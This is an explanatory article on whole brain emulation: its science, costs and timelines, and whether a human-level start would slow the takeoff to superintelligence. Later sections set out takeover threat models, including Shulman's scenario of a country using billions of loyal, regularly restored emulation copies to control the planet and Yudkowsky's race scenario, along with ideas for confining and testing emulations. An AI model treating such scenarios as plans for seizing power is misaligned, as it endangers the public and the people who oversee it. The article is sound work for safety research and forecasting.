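# Human-level brain emulations and the speed of the transition to superintelligence

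## What brain emulation is and what "takeoff" means

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce that brain's thinking and behaviour. Nobody has built one of a human brain. The plan is to scan a person's brain, use the scan to work out how its cells affect one another, and run the resulting model on a computer. The model should think much as the person did, so the computer would have human-level intelligence without anyone having designed that intelligence.

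Emulation is one of several routes by which machines might match and then surpass human intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared these routes in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Some writers think the transition to superintelligence would be more gradual if the first human-level machines were copies of people than if they were artificial intelligence built from scratch.

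### Copying a mind and designing one

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of physical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

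De novo AI, which includes today's language models, is artificial intelligence that people design or train without copying any particular brain. The line between de novo AI and brain emulation is not sharp. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, notes that developers might borrow only a few insights from the brain and end up with something very unlike a person. A poor emulation might also be humanlike without being anyone in particular, or manage some human tasks but be alien in other respects.

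The starting level of ability matters most for the pace of change. An accurate emulation has the abilities of its template, the person whose brain it copies. Nothing comparable determines how capable a de novo AI is when it first works well.

### The three technologies

Bostrom breaks emulation down into scanning, translation and simulation.

Current scanning methods destroy the brain. Researchers fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope, which can resolve individual synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another). Software aligns the images and traces each neuron through them, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome. Electron microscopes show the shape of the tissue but very little of its chemistry. A newer method, expansion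 microscopy, swells the tissue until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and preserves labels that mark particular proteins.

Translation turns the map into a working model. Each neuron becomes a set of equations that give its output for any pattern of input. The equations contain adjustable numbers, such as the strength of a synapse or the time a neuron needs to recover after firing, and a wiring diagram doesn't supply most of them. Researchers therefore also want recordings of the living brain, ideally from the animal they later scan, to set these numbers and check the finished model. Bostrom's scheme doesn't list recording separately, but Zanichelli and colleagues count it as a core capability alongside mapping and modelling. They expect single-neuron recording of a whole mammalian brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, so a human model would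 require inferring what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, which is still an unsolved problem.

Simulation is the running of the equations, and for a human brain it would take roughly the computing power of a large data centre.

### Takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to machine intelligence far beyond it. Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary from the same reading group, defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. The length determines which responses are feasible, since a government can pass laws during a slow takeoff but can do very little during a fast one.

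Bostrom models the speed with a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Progress quickens when effort rises or resistance falls. Bostrom pays special attention to crossover, the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Before crossover, feedback can be very weak, and it stays weak until a project supplies a large share of its own inputs. Suppose, in an example from the same summary, that Google makes its search engine 10% faster and that its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast.

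Bostrom expected the effort put into improving machine intelligence to increase once machines reached human level, and thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it, would probably fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but did not rule out a slow one. One participant in the reading group found this argument weak, objecting that projects often attract more interest and money without growing large enough to rival the rest of the world in producing what they need.

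That objection concerns a local lead, an advantage that one project or country holds over everyone else. Progress can be fast without a local lead. If every firm in the world could rent the same emulated workers, output might double every few months with nobody ahead. The economist Robin Hanson, a long-standing critic of the fast-takeoff argument, directs much of his doubt at the idea that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. A discontinuity is a jump in capability much larger than the earlier rate of progress would suggest. A takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity if progress was already fast and people could see the takeoff coming.

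One possible cause of a jump is a hardware overhang, meaning that when the software first works, enough computing power already exists to run many copies, or fast ones, immediately. If the first emulation needed a thousandth of the world's suitable computers, their owners could in principle run a thousand emulations soon afterwards. Another comment in the reading group questions whether such overhangs would last, since if extra hardware is cheap and helpful, developers should have been using it long before their system reached human level. This argument fits AI that improves gradually. It fits emulation only to the extent that unfinished emulations are useful.

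Machines can also exceed people in different ways, and *Superintelligence 5*, which covers Bostrom's chapter on the matter, describes three:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. The usual measure for emulations is the speed-up factor, the subjective time an emulation lives through divided by clock time. A factor of 1 is real time, and at a factor of 100 an emulation would get through a year of thought in under four days.
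- A collective superintelligence is a large group of minds that together far outperform any present human group. It does best on work that divides into parts, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do at any speed or in any number, much as humans do things that other animals cannot.

Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others. The differences still matter a great deal for emulations. The first emulations would be only as clever as the people scanned, but enough computing power might produce speed and collective superintelligence from them. Quality superintelligence would require someone to change the emulated mind itself.

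### Where emulation stands

Research has concentrated on five species. The table gives the position that Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Working model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | Complete, from about ten animals | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; tracing and proofreading unfinished | Particular circuits, such as one that controls eye position |
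| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete for the female brain and the male central nervous system | Whole-brain model that predicts some responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Brain regions only |
| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, nearly all of it without proofreading | Simplified tests of feasibility |

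The fruit fly is the most advanced case beyond very small nervous systems. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of the female brain, with 139,255 proofread neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes the male map, which Zanichelli and colleagues had already counted. That map contains 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which lets modellers connect a simulated brain to a simulated body.

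Hobbyists did so at once, and videos of virtual flies playing computer games circulated. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault (2026) examined how the demonstrations worked and wrote, "We have not uploaded flies." Most of the demonstrations whose source he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that appeared to play Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had trained on a single track and made little use of visual input.

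The scientific models are more modest and more informative. Shiu and colleagues (2024) gave every neuron in the fly brain identical properties. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses and multiplying by one constant, which they found by trial and error. When they switched on the neurons that sense sugar, activity spread through the network in patterns that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The fact that such a crude model works at all is evidence that wiring carries much of the information in a fly's brain. It is weaker evidence about people because, as Mineault points out, fly brains vary little from one fly to another, while learning shapes much more of how mammalian cortex works. The model also covers very little of what a fly does. Max Schons, project lead of the 2025 report, observes in his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that the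 modellers silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and that their fly could not fly, learn, socialise or sing.

The closest thing to a human-scale brain model dates from 2024, when researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of biological time and ran 120 times slower than real time. The team had no human wiring diagram, so they extrapolated one from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells.

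### Why present models cannot learn

In a living brain, thinking and learning happen in the same tissue at the same time. Signals pass between neurons in milliseconds. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and over days and weeks some disappear and new ones form. Biologists understand the fast signalling well, but they understand the slower changes, called plasticity, less well the longer those changes take.

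Most models therefore leave long-term plasticity out. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on AI strategy, compares them to a neural network with frozen weights. Such an emulation could process its current input and behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. The rules of plasticity are hard to obtain because the microscopes that resolve synapses destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same synapses across a whole brain from one day to the next. Getting the rules slightly wrong might also do harm, since antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all act on the molecular machinery of learning, and all alter mood or memory. An emulation with faulty rules might be recognisably the same person with an altered personality, or it might drift into states that no living brain can enter.

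This gap matters a great deal for takeoff. An emulated researcher who forgets the morning's results by the afternoon will not speed up science, however many copies are running. To contribute to a takeoff, an emulation has to learn over months and years, and no model of any animal comes close to that.

### Costs, dates and the order of arrival

Schons thinks that a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, could arrive in three to eight years and cost on the order of $100 million. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, gives the same range, but one of the institute's scientists co-wrote the 2025 report, so the two estimates are not independent. If emulations of small brains succeed, Schons's optimistic estimate is that a first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about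 $1 billion, and a first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and by 20 to 50 years for the human.

Even these figures depend on steep falls in price. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has dropped from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. It would have to fall to one cent for a whole human brain to be mapped for $1 billion. Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to pool data from many brains. A copy of a particular person, with that person's memories and skills, is further off, and the argument about takeoff generally concerns such copies.

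Highly capable AI will very probably come first, most likely by a decade or more. The 2026 memo predicts artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do intellectual work across the board as people can, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. It finds essentially no overlap with the dates for human emulation. It takes the emulation dates largely from Schons and the 2025 report, so the three sources amount to one body of evidence. If such AI arrives within five to ten years, it will precede even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation by more than a decade. If it takes 20 years, the gap shrinks to a few years, unless emulation is also delayed, which Schons allows is possible.

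AI could shorten the wait for emulation but not eliminate it. A superintelligent AI that started on the problem tomorrow would still need, by the memo's estimate, 3 to 12 months to work out how neurons change, because cultured neurons take one to three months to mature before each round of experiments. Testing the whole process on mice would take another two to four months, and scanning and reconstructing a human brain two to four more. These steps mostly have to happen in sequence, so the total would be about six months if nearly everything went right the first time, and more realistically over a year. Schons also doubts there is a dramatic shortcut, since much of the work is handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows.

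The claim that emulation would make the transition gentler therefore applies only if AI progress stalls for decades while neuroscience continues, or if governments hold AI back long enough for emulation to catch up. The memo describes the second possibility as remote, with a rough guess of 1% that emulations would prove useful for safety and that the world would also agree to a moratorium. If governments did hold AI back, the first emulations would arrive in a world already full of computers bought for AI, so the transition would be less gradual than the phrase "human-level start" suggests.

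## The argument that a human-level start slows the transition

By 2009, many people who worried about advanced AI hoped that emulation would come first. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Anna Salamon mentions an informal poll of workshop participants at that year's Singularity Summit. The vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

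One reason for this hope was the expected pace of change. Anders Sandberg (2011), a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in a mailing-list thread titled *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?* that an emulated brain would be messy inside and expensive to run. Making it more intelligent would be slow, although its owners could get more brainpower by running extra copies or running them faster. He therefore expected a softer takeoff, in which no single agent with a single set of aims came to control most of the world's resources. Emulations would also have roughly human motives, so the laws and markets that keep unreliable people working together would still constrain them.

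Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. An accurate emulation starts with the abilities of its template.
2. Copying a brain adds no ability that the template lacked.
3. The first gains beyond human level therefore come from running emulations faster or in larger numbers, not from better minds.
4. Gains in speed and number arrive gradually, and people can see them coming.
5. People therefore have more time to respond than if de novo AI had passed human level in a leap.

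Step 5 compares emulations with de novo AI, so it depends on the two behaving differently. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which programmers lack only one key insight, and finding it could take their system from below human ability to far above it without stopping in between. A newly finished emulation could not make this jump, because it is a copy of a person. Sandberg accepted that if AI cannot take off so abruptly either, the distinction between the two cases blurs. He thought soft takeoffs much more likely than hard ones, but added that nobody had a good theory for judging the odds.

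### The starting level and the first gains

Steps 1 and 2 are close to true by definition, since a copy much cleverer than its template would be a bad copy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects AI to improve itself very rapidly, had this thought in 2008 when he read Hanson's account of an economy run by emulations. His first impulse was to reply that emulations are "just people in silicon instead of carbon", and that Hanson's scenario was only more of the same at a higher speed. The exchange is collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

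*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) argues that the first emulation would be unlikely to bring an immediate takeover by machines, because the world already had 7 billion minds of human-level intelligence and none of them had taken over. The first de novo AI, by contrast, might be vastly more capable than the smartest humans. The argument is convincing for one emulation running in real time, but much less so for a million copies of one person, because they could share a single set of aims, which the 7 billion never have.

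Eth's paper compares emulation and de novo AI with a third route, neuromorphic AI, which borrows features of the brain's design without copying a particular person's brain. The more a system resembles a brain, the messier it is, and the harder it is to give it the values its designers choose. Only a very close copy brings human values with it. Expected safety therefore follows a J-shaped curve as resemblance to the brain increases, falling to its lowest point at neuromorphic AI and then rising steeply to its highest at emulation.

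Eth's reasoning about the speed of takeoff is close to Sandberg's. Eth argues that the brain's messy structure and built-in constraints may limit how quickly anyone could raise an emulation's intelligence, so humanity would probably be able to "pull the brakes" on a dangerous one. Eth gives no estimate of how long such improvements would take, and the conclusion is based on a qualitative comparison between two kinds of machine that nobody had built.

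Step 3 holds only while the emulated mind stays hard to improve, and Yudkowsky moved away from his first reaction for this reason. Hanson had supposed that engineers would soon make emulations several orders of magnitude cheaper to run. Yudkowsky answered that a technology able to make the software a thousand times more efficient without driving the emulations insane could also upgrade them. Hanson replied that he was measuring the savings against a first emulation that would probably contain far more detail than it needed. If he is right, engineers could make emulations much cheaper by leaving out detail, without making them cleverer than people.

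Another reason for doubt, from Bostrom, is that enhancing an emulation could be much easier than creating the first one. The first requires enormous advances in scanning and image interpretation, while enhancement is essentially a software problem. He thinks the difficulty might plummet once the first emulation worked, then rise again as programmers used up the easy improvements. Step 3 therefore fits the beginning of the transition better than what follows, and nobody knows how long the beginning would last.

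### Why speed and number need not grow gradually

Step 4 has the least support, because adding copies of a mind takes only more computers, while improving it takes research. Bostrom observes that in the short term, twice the money buys about twice the computers, and a project that rents cloud servers doesn't have to wait for delivery. The cost depends on how much computing power each copy uses. In his example, a project could scale up a program that runs on an ordinary PC by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. A program that needs a whole supercomputer would cost far more to scale up.

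On present estimates, running an emulation would take a supercomputer, so the number of emulations might indeed grow gradually at first. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) considers the case where computing power is abundant and emulations could undergo an "extremely rapid population explosion". The template's intelligence doesn't affect which case applies.

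The claim that people could see the change coming has better grounds. Outsiders can watch the scanning and modelling technologies develop. Bostrom says that once an insect's brain had been emulated, people could make a decent guess at how far away a human emulation was. Because emulation requires so much slow preliminary work, he was confident in 2014 that it was at least 15 or 20 years away. AI may offer no such milestone, and its researchers could seem lost until an unexpected breakthrough showed that they were nearly finished.

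However, this is foresight about when the first emulation will arrive, not about the pace afterwards. A government might know the date ten years ahead and still not know whether ten emulations or ten million would be running a month later.

### Bostrom's two reasons for a slower takeoff

In chapter 14 of his book, Bostrom lists a slower takeoff as one of three supposed advantages of emulation. The other two are that people understand the strengths and weaknesses of human intelligence better than those of an AI, and that emulations would inherit human motives. He writes that it is "not clear why" emulation should lead to a slower takeoff. He offers two possible reasons, each beginning with "perhaps".

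The first concerns hardware overhang. Emulation is a less efficient use of computers than AI can be, so the overhang might be smaller.

The 2026 AI strategy memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, with a central estimate of 20,000. It also uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. On these rough figures, about 5,000 emulations could run at once if they used every chip. The same chips could instead run about 6 to 12 million instances of a leading AI model, or 1,250 to 2,500 for each emulation.

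These figures support Bostrom's reason if the two technologies arrive on the same date, but that is unlikely. A less efficient technology can have a larger overhang if it arrives later. Suppose that the stock of chips doubled only every two years after 2027 and that emulation arrived in 2047. The stock would be about a thousand times larger, enough to run roughly 5 million emulations even if the software had become no more efficient.

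Bostrom's other reason is that an AI might use all the available computing power to form one giant, integrated intellect. Emulations, he suggests, would forgo quality superintelligence and surpass humanity only in speed and population size. This is step 3 again, and it weakens if programmers find it easy to experiment on emulated brains, as Bostrom thinks they might.

Even if emulation did slow the takeoff, Bostrom doubts that the result would be wholly good. A slower takeoff would help people keep control, but it would also make a multipolar outcome more likely, in which several competing powers have advanced machine intelligence and none dominates. He thinks it very doubtful that this outcome would be desirable. Sandberg, by contrast, counted the lack of a dominant agent as an advantage because many agents can restrain one another, though he acknowledged that competition between groups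 could lead to conflict. Bostrom also expects de novo AI to follow emulation and surpass it, so a second transition would still come after a slow first one.

### A reason to expect the faster change from emulation

Katja Grace, who led the reading group on Bostrom's book, was more sceptical still. She remarks in *Superintelligence 27* that an emulation transition might be the faster of the two, because there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress.

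She explains the reason in *Discontinuous paths*. Technology almost always improves fairly smoothly because people design one improvement after another, but with emulation they would in effect be stealing a finished design. Her analogy is an advanced civilisation that keeps its nanotechnology locked up nearby. For years, better lock-picking tools would produce no nanotechnology. Then one more small advance would open the lock, and the thieves' nanotechnology would leap forward.

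The jump Grace describes ends at human level, so it is compatible with step 1. But it makes the arrival of emulation much more abrupt, since the world could go quickly from having no useful emulations to having digital workers with all the abilities of a skilled adult. Grace raises a difficulty for her own view. She believes jumps are rare, yet many people expect AI to jump too, for entirely different reasons, and it would be strange for both main routes to superintelligence to involve one.

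### A case for safety that relies on speed

In 2011 Salamon gave a conference talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, her colleague at the Singularity Institute. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI (2014) released the talk's transcript. Salamon and Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, give four reasons why digital intelligence could bring more change, and faster, than the world has seen since the Industrial Revolution:

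- Owners can copy it, and a large hardware overhang could soon allow billions of copies.
- It can move to faster hardware, which a biological brain cannot do.
- Copies of a single mind have fewer problems coordinating with one another.
- It can improve itself. An AI as good at research as its designers could work on its own design.

Emulations would benefit from copying, faster hardware and easier coordination without any change to the emulated mind. Only self-improvement looks harder for an emulation than for an AI. Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, software so tangled that it is hard to change one part without disturbing others. But evolution improved brains by trying variations, and she argues that people could do the same by changing an emulation's biology or education. They could then copy any version that worked onto every available computer.

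Salamon does not think a world of emulations would be stable. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can do it faster, so emulation leads to AGI unless research somehow stops permanently.

She nevertheless thinks emulation would probably improve humanity's chances. Because emulations would be much like people, society could prepare rules and safeguards for them before they existed. Researchers could test an emulation, restart it from a saved state and test it again, then confine it to a narrow role. Emulations that ran faster as computers improved would also experience less hardware progress per subjective year, so they could more easily keep track of their own AI experiments.

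Her most striking reason is that fast emulations would give the leading project more subjective time to work on safety before others catch up. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a project with that lead ran emulations at 1,000 times human speed, the emulations would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. Bostrom makes a similar calculation, in which a six-month lead becomes 50,000 subjective years at a speed-up factor of 100,000.

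This reasoning holds only if emulations run very fast and the project is well ahead of its rivals. For everyone outside the project, the transition would then be abrupt, since a rival government would still have only four years to react. The 2026 memo puts the highest feasible speed at about five times real time. At that speed, a four-year lead would give the emulations 20 subjective years, so both the benefit and the danger would be smaller.

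### Four meanings of "gentler"

A transition can be gentle in one respect and violent in another. *Digital minds takeoff scenarios*, which concerns the arrival of digital minds whose welfare matters, treats speed, timing, distribution, and gradual or discontinuous progress as separate dimensions. In arguments about emulation, "gentler" can mean at least four things:

- No jump in ability: no machine mind suddenly becomes far cleverer than the cleverest person.
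- Slower economic change: output, wages and employment change at something closer to their present pace.
- More calendar time: more months or years pass between the first human-level machine and superintelligence.
- No local lead: no single project or country pulls far ahead of the rest.

The premises strongly support the first claim, that there would be no jump in ability past human level, but only for a single mind. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. On that measure, chess programs made a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years. Whether emulation would produce a jump depends on what one measures. It might produce none in the ability of the best single mind but, once copies were cheap, an enormous one in the amount of skilled work that a given budget could buy.

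For this reason the premises do little to show that economic change would be slower. A company could transform the market for accountants with a hundred thousand emulations of an ordinary accountant, provided they cost less than human staff. The main obstacle at first would be expense. The memo puts an hour of emulated work at $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the cost of a senior knowledge worker. That price reflects the hardware an emulation needs, so it would not depend on the ability of the person emulated.

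Whether people would have more calendar time depends largely on how fast the emulations run. Sandberg wrote that upgrading emulations would be slow relative to the timescales of "at least the emulation society", but that society might run much faster than a human one. If an improvement took 50 subjective years and the emulations working on it ran at 100 times human speed, they would finish it in six months. Emulations would have had 50 years to adapt to the idea, but six months might be too short for a human legislature to pass a law about it.

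A human-level start gives even less direct support to the claim that no party would gain a local lead. AI Impacts notes that a party could arguably gain a decisive strategic advantage only through some large discontinuity, which seems to favour emulation. But the discontinuity could be in the number of emulations. In his 2008 comments on Hanson's scenario, Shulman imagined a leading country that already controlled a large share of the world's computers. It would scan a few loyal experts, test their copies exhaustively and regularly restore them from saved states to keep their loyalties from drifting. Billions of person-years of work by such copies could then give the country control of the planet.

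Hanson found this wildly implausible. He replied that human projects leak information, and that a project seeking profit would choose people to emulate for their earning power and their sanity as emulations, not for extreme loyalty. He also expected copies to quarrel, as twins and ideologues do. The two men disagreed about secrecy, loyalty and motives, but neither assumed that the first emulations would be smarter than people.

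Hanson had earlier listed 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. They include unequal resources, leaks of information, and whether quality depends on a few crucial choices or on many small ones. The level of ability at which a new technology starts is not among them. Unequal resources could matter a great deal for emulation. Bostrom points out that a hardware overhang helps small projects compete with large ones, because being able to buy more powerful computers then matters less. If emulations were so inefficient that there was little overhang, the takeoff might be slower, but the richest projects would have a larger advantage.

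## Animal, partial and impaired emulations before the first full one

Grace's comparison with a stolen design suggests that useful emulation would arrive all at once, but the argument for a gentler transition depends on it arriving in stages. Researchers will probably emulate animals before people, and their first human emulations may be slow, expensive and mentally damaged. Such stages would give everyone else time to prepare, provided they lasted for years and outsiders could recognise them.

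### From worm to human

A fruit fly has about 460 times as many neurons as the roundworm *C. elegans*, a mouse about 500 times as many as a fly, and a person about 1,200 times as many as a mouse.

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system since 1986, which ought to make the worm easy to emulate. In the 2010s the OpenWorm project combined the diagram with models of the worm's body and of its ion channels, the pores through which charge enters and leaves a cell. In BAAIWorm, a later model by Chinese researchers, the virtual worm's movements changed what it sensed, and its sensations changed how it moved. A real worm can learn to associate a smell with an experience, but the behaviour of these models is still limited and often inaccurate, according to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. The guide also notes how little money the work has received.

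One difficulty is a shortage of recordings from living brains. The best single-cell recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons, 80% of a larval zebrafish's, 2% of a mouse's, 1% of a fruit fly's and almost none of a human's. Schons thinks robust recording of a whole mouse brain may not come until late this century, if at all.

The most publicised fly model appeared in March 2026, when the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly. It follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to groom when virtual dust collects on it, and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the method. The program alternates between brain and body in steps of 15 milliseconds:

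1. It converts events in the virtual world, such as a foot touching sugar, into activity in the matching sensory neurons.
2. It updates the simplified whole-brain model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024.
3. It reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body.
4. It passes those commands to controllers that move a body with 87 joints, and the movement changes what the fly senses next.

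The brain model controls less of the fly's movement than the video suggests. The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model only sends them commands to turn, speed up or groom. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but the engineers used only a few and set by hand how strongly each affects movement. The simulated visual system has little influence on behaviour so far. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

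Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues posted a preprint showing that a virtual fly's ability to walk proves little about its brain model. They got the fly to walk by connecting its virtual body to a simulation of the worm's nervous system and using deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to teach an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* also quotes the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who thinks that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company's fly was not a full copy. The better evidence for his model is still its match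 with the feeding and grooming circuits of real flies, which he reported before anyone connected it to a body.

In 2020 Billeh and colleagues modelled about 52,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, less than 0.1% of the brain, and adjusted the connections until the firing patterns matched recordings from living mice. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, modelled 4.2 million rat neurons, about 2% of a rat's brain. Both teams had to make assumptions about the wiring. Schons knows of no rodent brain model that controls a virtual body. Futurism reports that Eon says it aims to emulate a mouse next and eventually reach human scale.

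The 2024 simulation at Fudan University had about as many neurons as a human brain, but its wiring was invented. Research therefore hasn't progressed one species at a time from small brains to large ones. The worm still hasn't been successfully emulated after four decades, work on the fly is further along in some respects, and the largest simulation is the least faithful. The number of neurons in the latest model is a poor guide to how far away a human emulation is.

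### What animal emulations could warn of

A faithful mouse emulation would be a much better guide, and its developers could hardly keep it secret, because mapping the brain takes so long. On an earlier estimate, collecting the images alone would have taken 20 electron microscopes about five years of continuous running, and the whole map would have taken up to 17 years. Schons now sees a path to a full map in about five years for $100 million. That is still ample notice, but the estimate has fallen by more than two-thirds, and a government that relied on the old figure would have expected the map about a decade too late.

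Outsiders also need a way to judge whether an emulation has succeeded. In March 2026, Eon's chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly, and the claim drew millions of views before the company explained its method. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes research on brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and criteria of success. Zanichelli and colleagues had already identified the lack of standard tests as one of the field's main problems. They want tests that cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as predictions of neural activity. ZAPBench is a start towards such a test for the larval zebrafish, scoring models on how well they forecast the activity of more than 70,000 recorded neurons. Without such tests, several false claims about fly emulations may lead people to ignore a later, true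 claim about a mouse.

Even a mouse emulation that passed every test would not reveal some faults in human emulations, such as losing the grasp of language or the ability to plan a year ahead. In 2008, Yudkowsky listed as a likely problem with emulations that many smart people who seemed nice at first would slowly go insane in the same way. Researchers could find such a fault only by running a human emulation for a long subjective time, which would take years at real speed.

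### A slow and damaged beginning

The first human emulations could serve as a warning if they worked too poorly to be useful. James Miller, an economist who contributed to Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 exchange, described such a start in a short piece, *Billion Dollar Bots*. He imagined a group that would spend $300 million renting other people's computers at off-peak times instead of buying its own. If 1,000 hours were enough to prove that the emulation worked, the group could rent roughly $3 billion worth of hardware.

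Miller thought the first emulation might run at a tenth of human speed, so an emulated researcher would take ten years to do a year's work. If computers doubled in speed every two years, it would take almost seven years to reach human speed. No employer would want it in the meantime, but everyone could see that cheaper and faster emulations were coming.

In Miller's story, there is a delay between the first emulation and emulations that can compete for jobs because the first builders don't need to make a profit. Rich people and firms want the prestige of being first, so they build an emulation as soon as they can afford one. The larger the loss they will accept, the earlier the first emulation comes and the longer the delay.

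Miller did not expect people to use that time well. He thought governments would spend trillions on crash programmes once cheap emulations were clearly possible. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer to go slowly and make the technology safe, but each would gain by taking risks, whatever the other did. Hanson objected that there need not be a race to win. If Miller was right, however, a visible but feeble first emulation would set off a race and shorten the time available to prepare.

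Damage to the emulated mind, like slowness, could hold back progress. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) allowed that a sufficiently accurate process might preserve all of a person's beliefs, desires and personality, but thought a cruder process would likely come first and produce "a distorted human-ish mind". Present forecasts fit this expectation. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that expert dates for human emulation generally refer to simulating a brain for a few seconds, not for any useful length of time. After that, but before any emulation could hold down a job, there might be some that lasted for minutes before failing, some that could talk but not form memories, and some with something like dementia or psychosis.

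### The case for a threshold

All of this assumes that a flawed emulation partly works. It might not work at all. Hanson, who generally argues against sudden change, has stated this possibility most clearly.

In June 2011 Hanson debated Yudkowsky at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. He opposed the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming or industry had (Hanson 2011, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*). During audience questions, he volunteered that emulation was a concrete case that fitted Yudkowsky's worries much better than most. He said an emulation is worthless until it functions, but once it does, it works as well as a person and its owner can make many copies.

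Yudkowsky restated the point more generally: laboratories around the world might improve their emulation technology little by little, but the quality of the emulations would jump at "a sharp threshold". Hanson agreed, saying that an emulation that was almost right would not work. He compared it to a signal from aliens that sounds like noise until someone finds the code, and then delivers a stream of technical secrets. Yudkowsky compared it to dialling a telephone number, where getting 90% of the digits right does not get you 90% of the person.

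Hanson agreed about the threshold, but he said that crossing it would give the first project enormous economic power only if computing was already cheap. He thought it more likely that computing would still be expensive when everything else was ready.

Three years earlier, Yudkowsky had imagined such a threshold in a race between states. In his scenario, most teams' emulations have seizures and memory faults too severe for research. One team, a day ahead, has emulations just sane enough to start repairing themselves. If they run at 10,000 times human speed, they have more than a year of subjective time for every hour that passes outside. He said he did not really believe in this scenario, which also assumed very advanced nanotechnology. He also accepted that accurate emulations running at a hundredth of human speed would confer no special advantage.

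The opposing intuition is that people nearly always make a bad version of a thing before a good one. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* associates this argument with the AI researcher Paul Christiano and asks whether he would apply it to emulation. The evidence so far favours a bad but partly working version. Shiu and colleagues' fly model is crude but gets some circuits right, so an imperfect model can still partly work. Living human brains also tolerate a good deal of interference. Many people do demanding work after a minor stroke, or while taking drugs that alter chemical signalling throughout the brain. Yudkowsky's comparison with a telephone exchange is misleading because an exchange lacks this tolerance.

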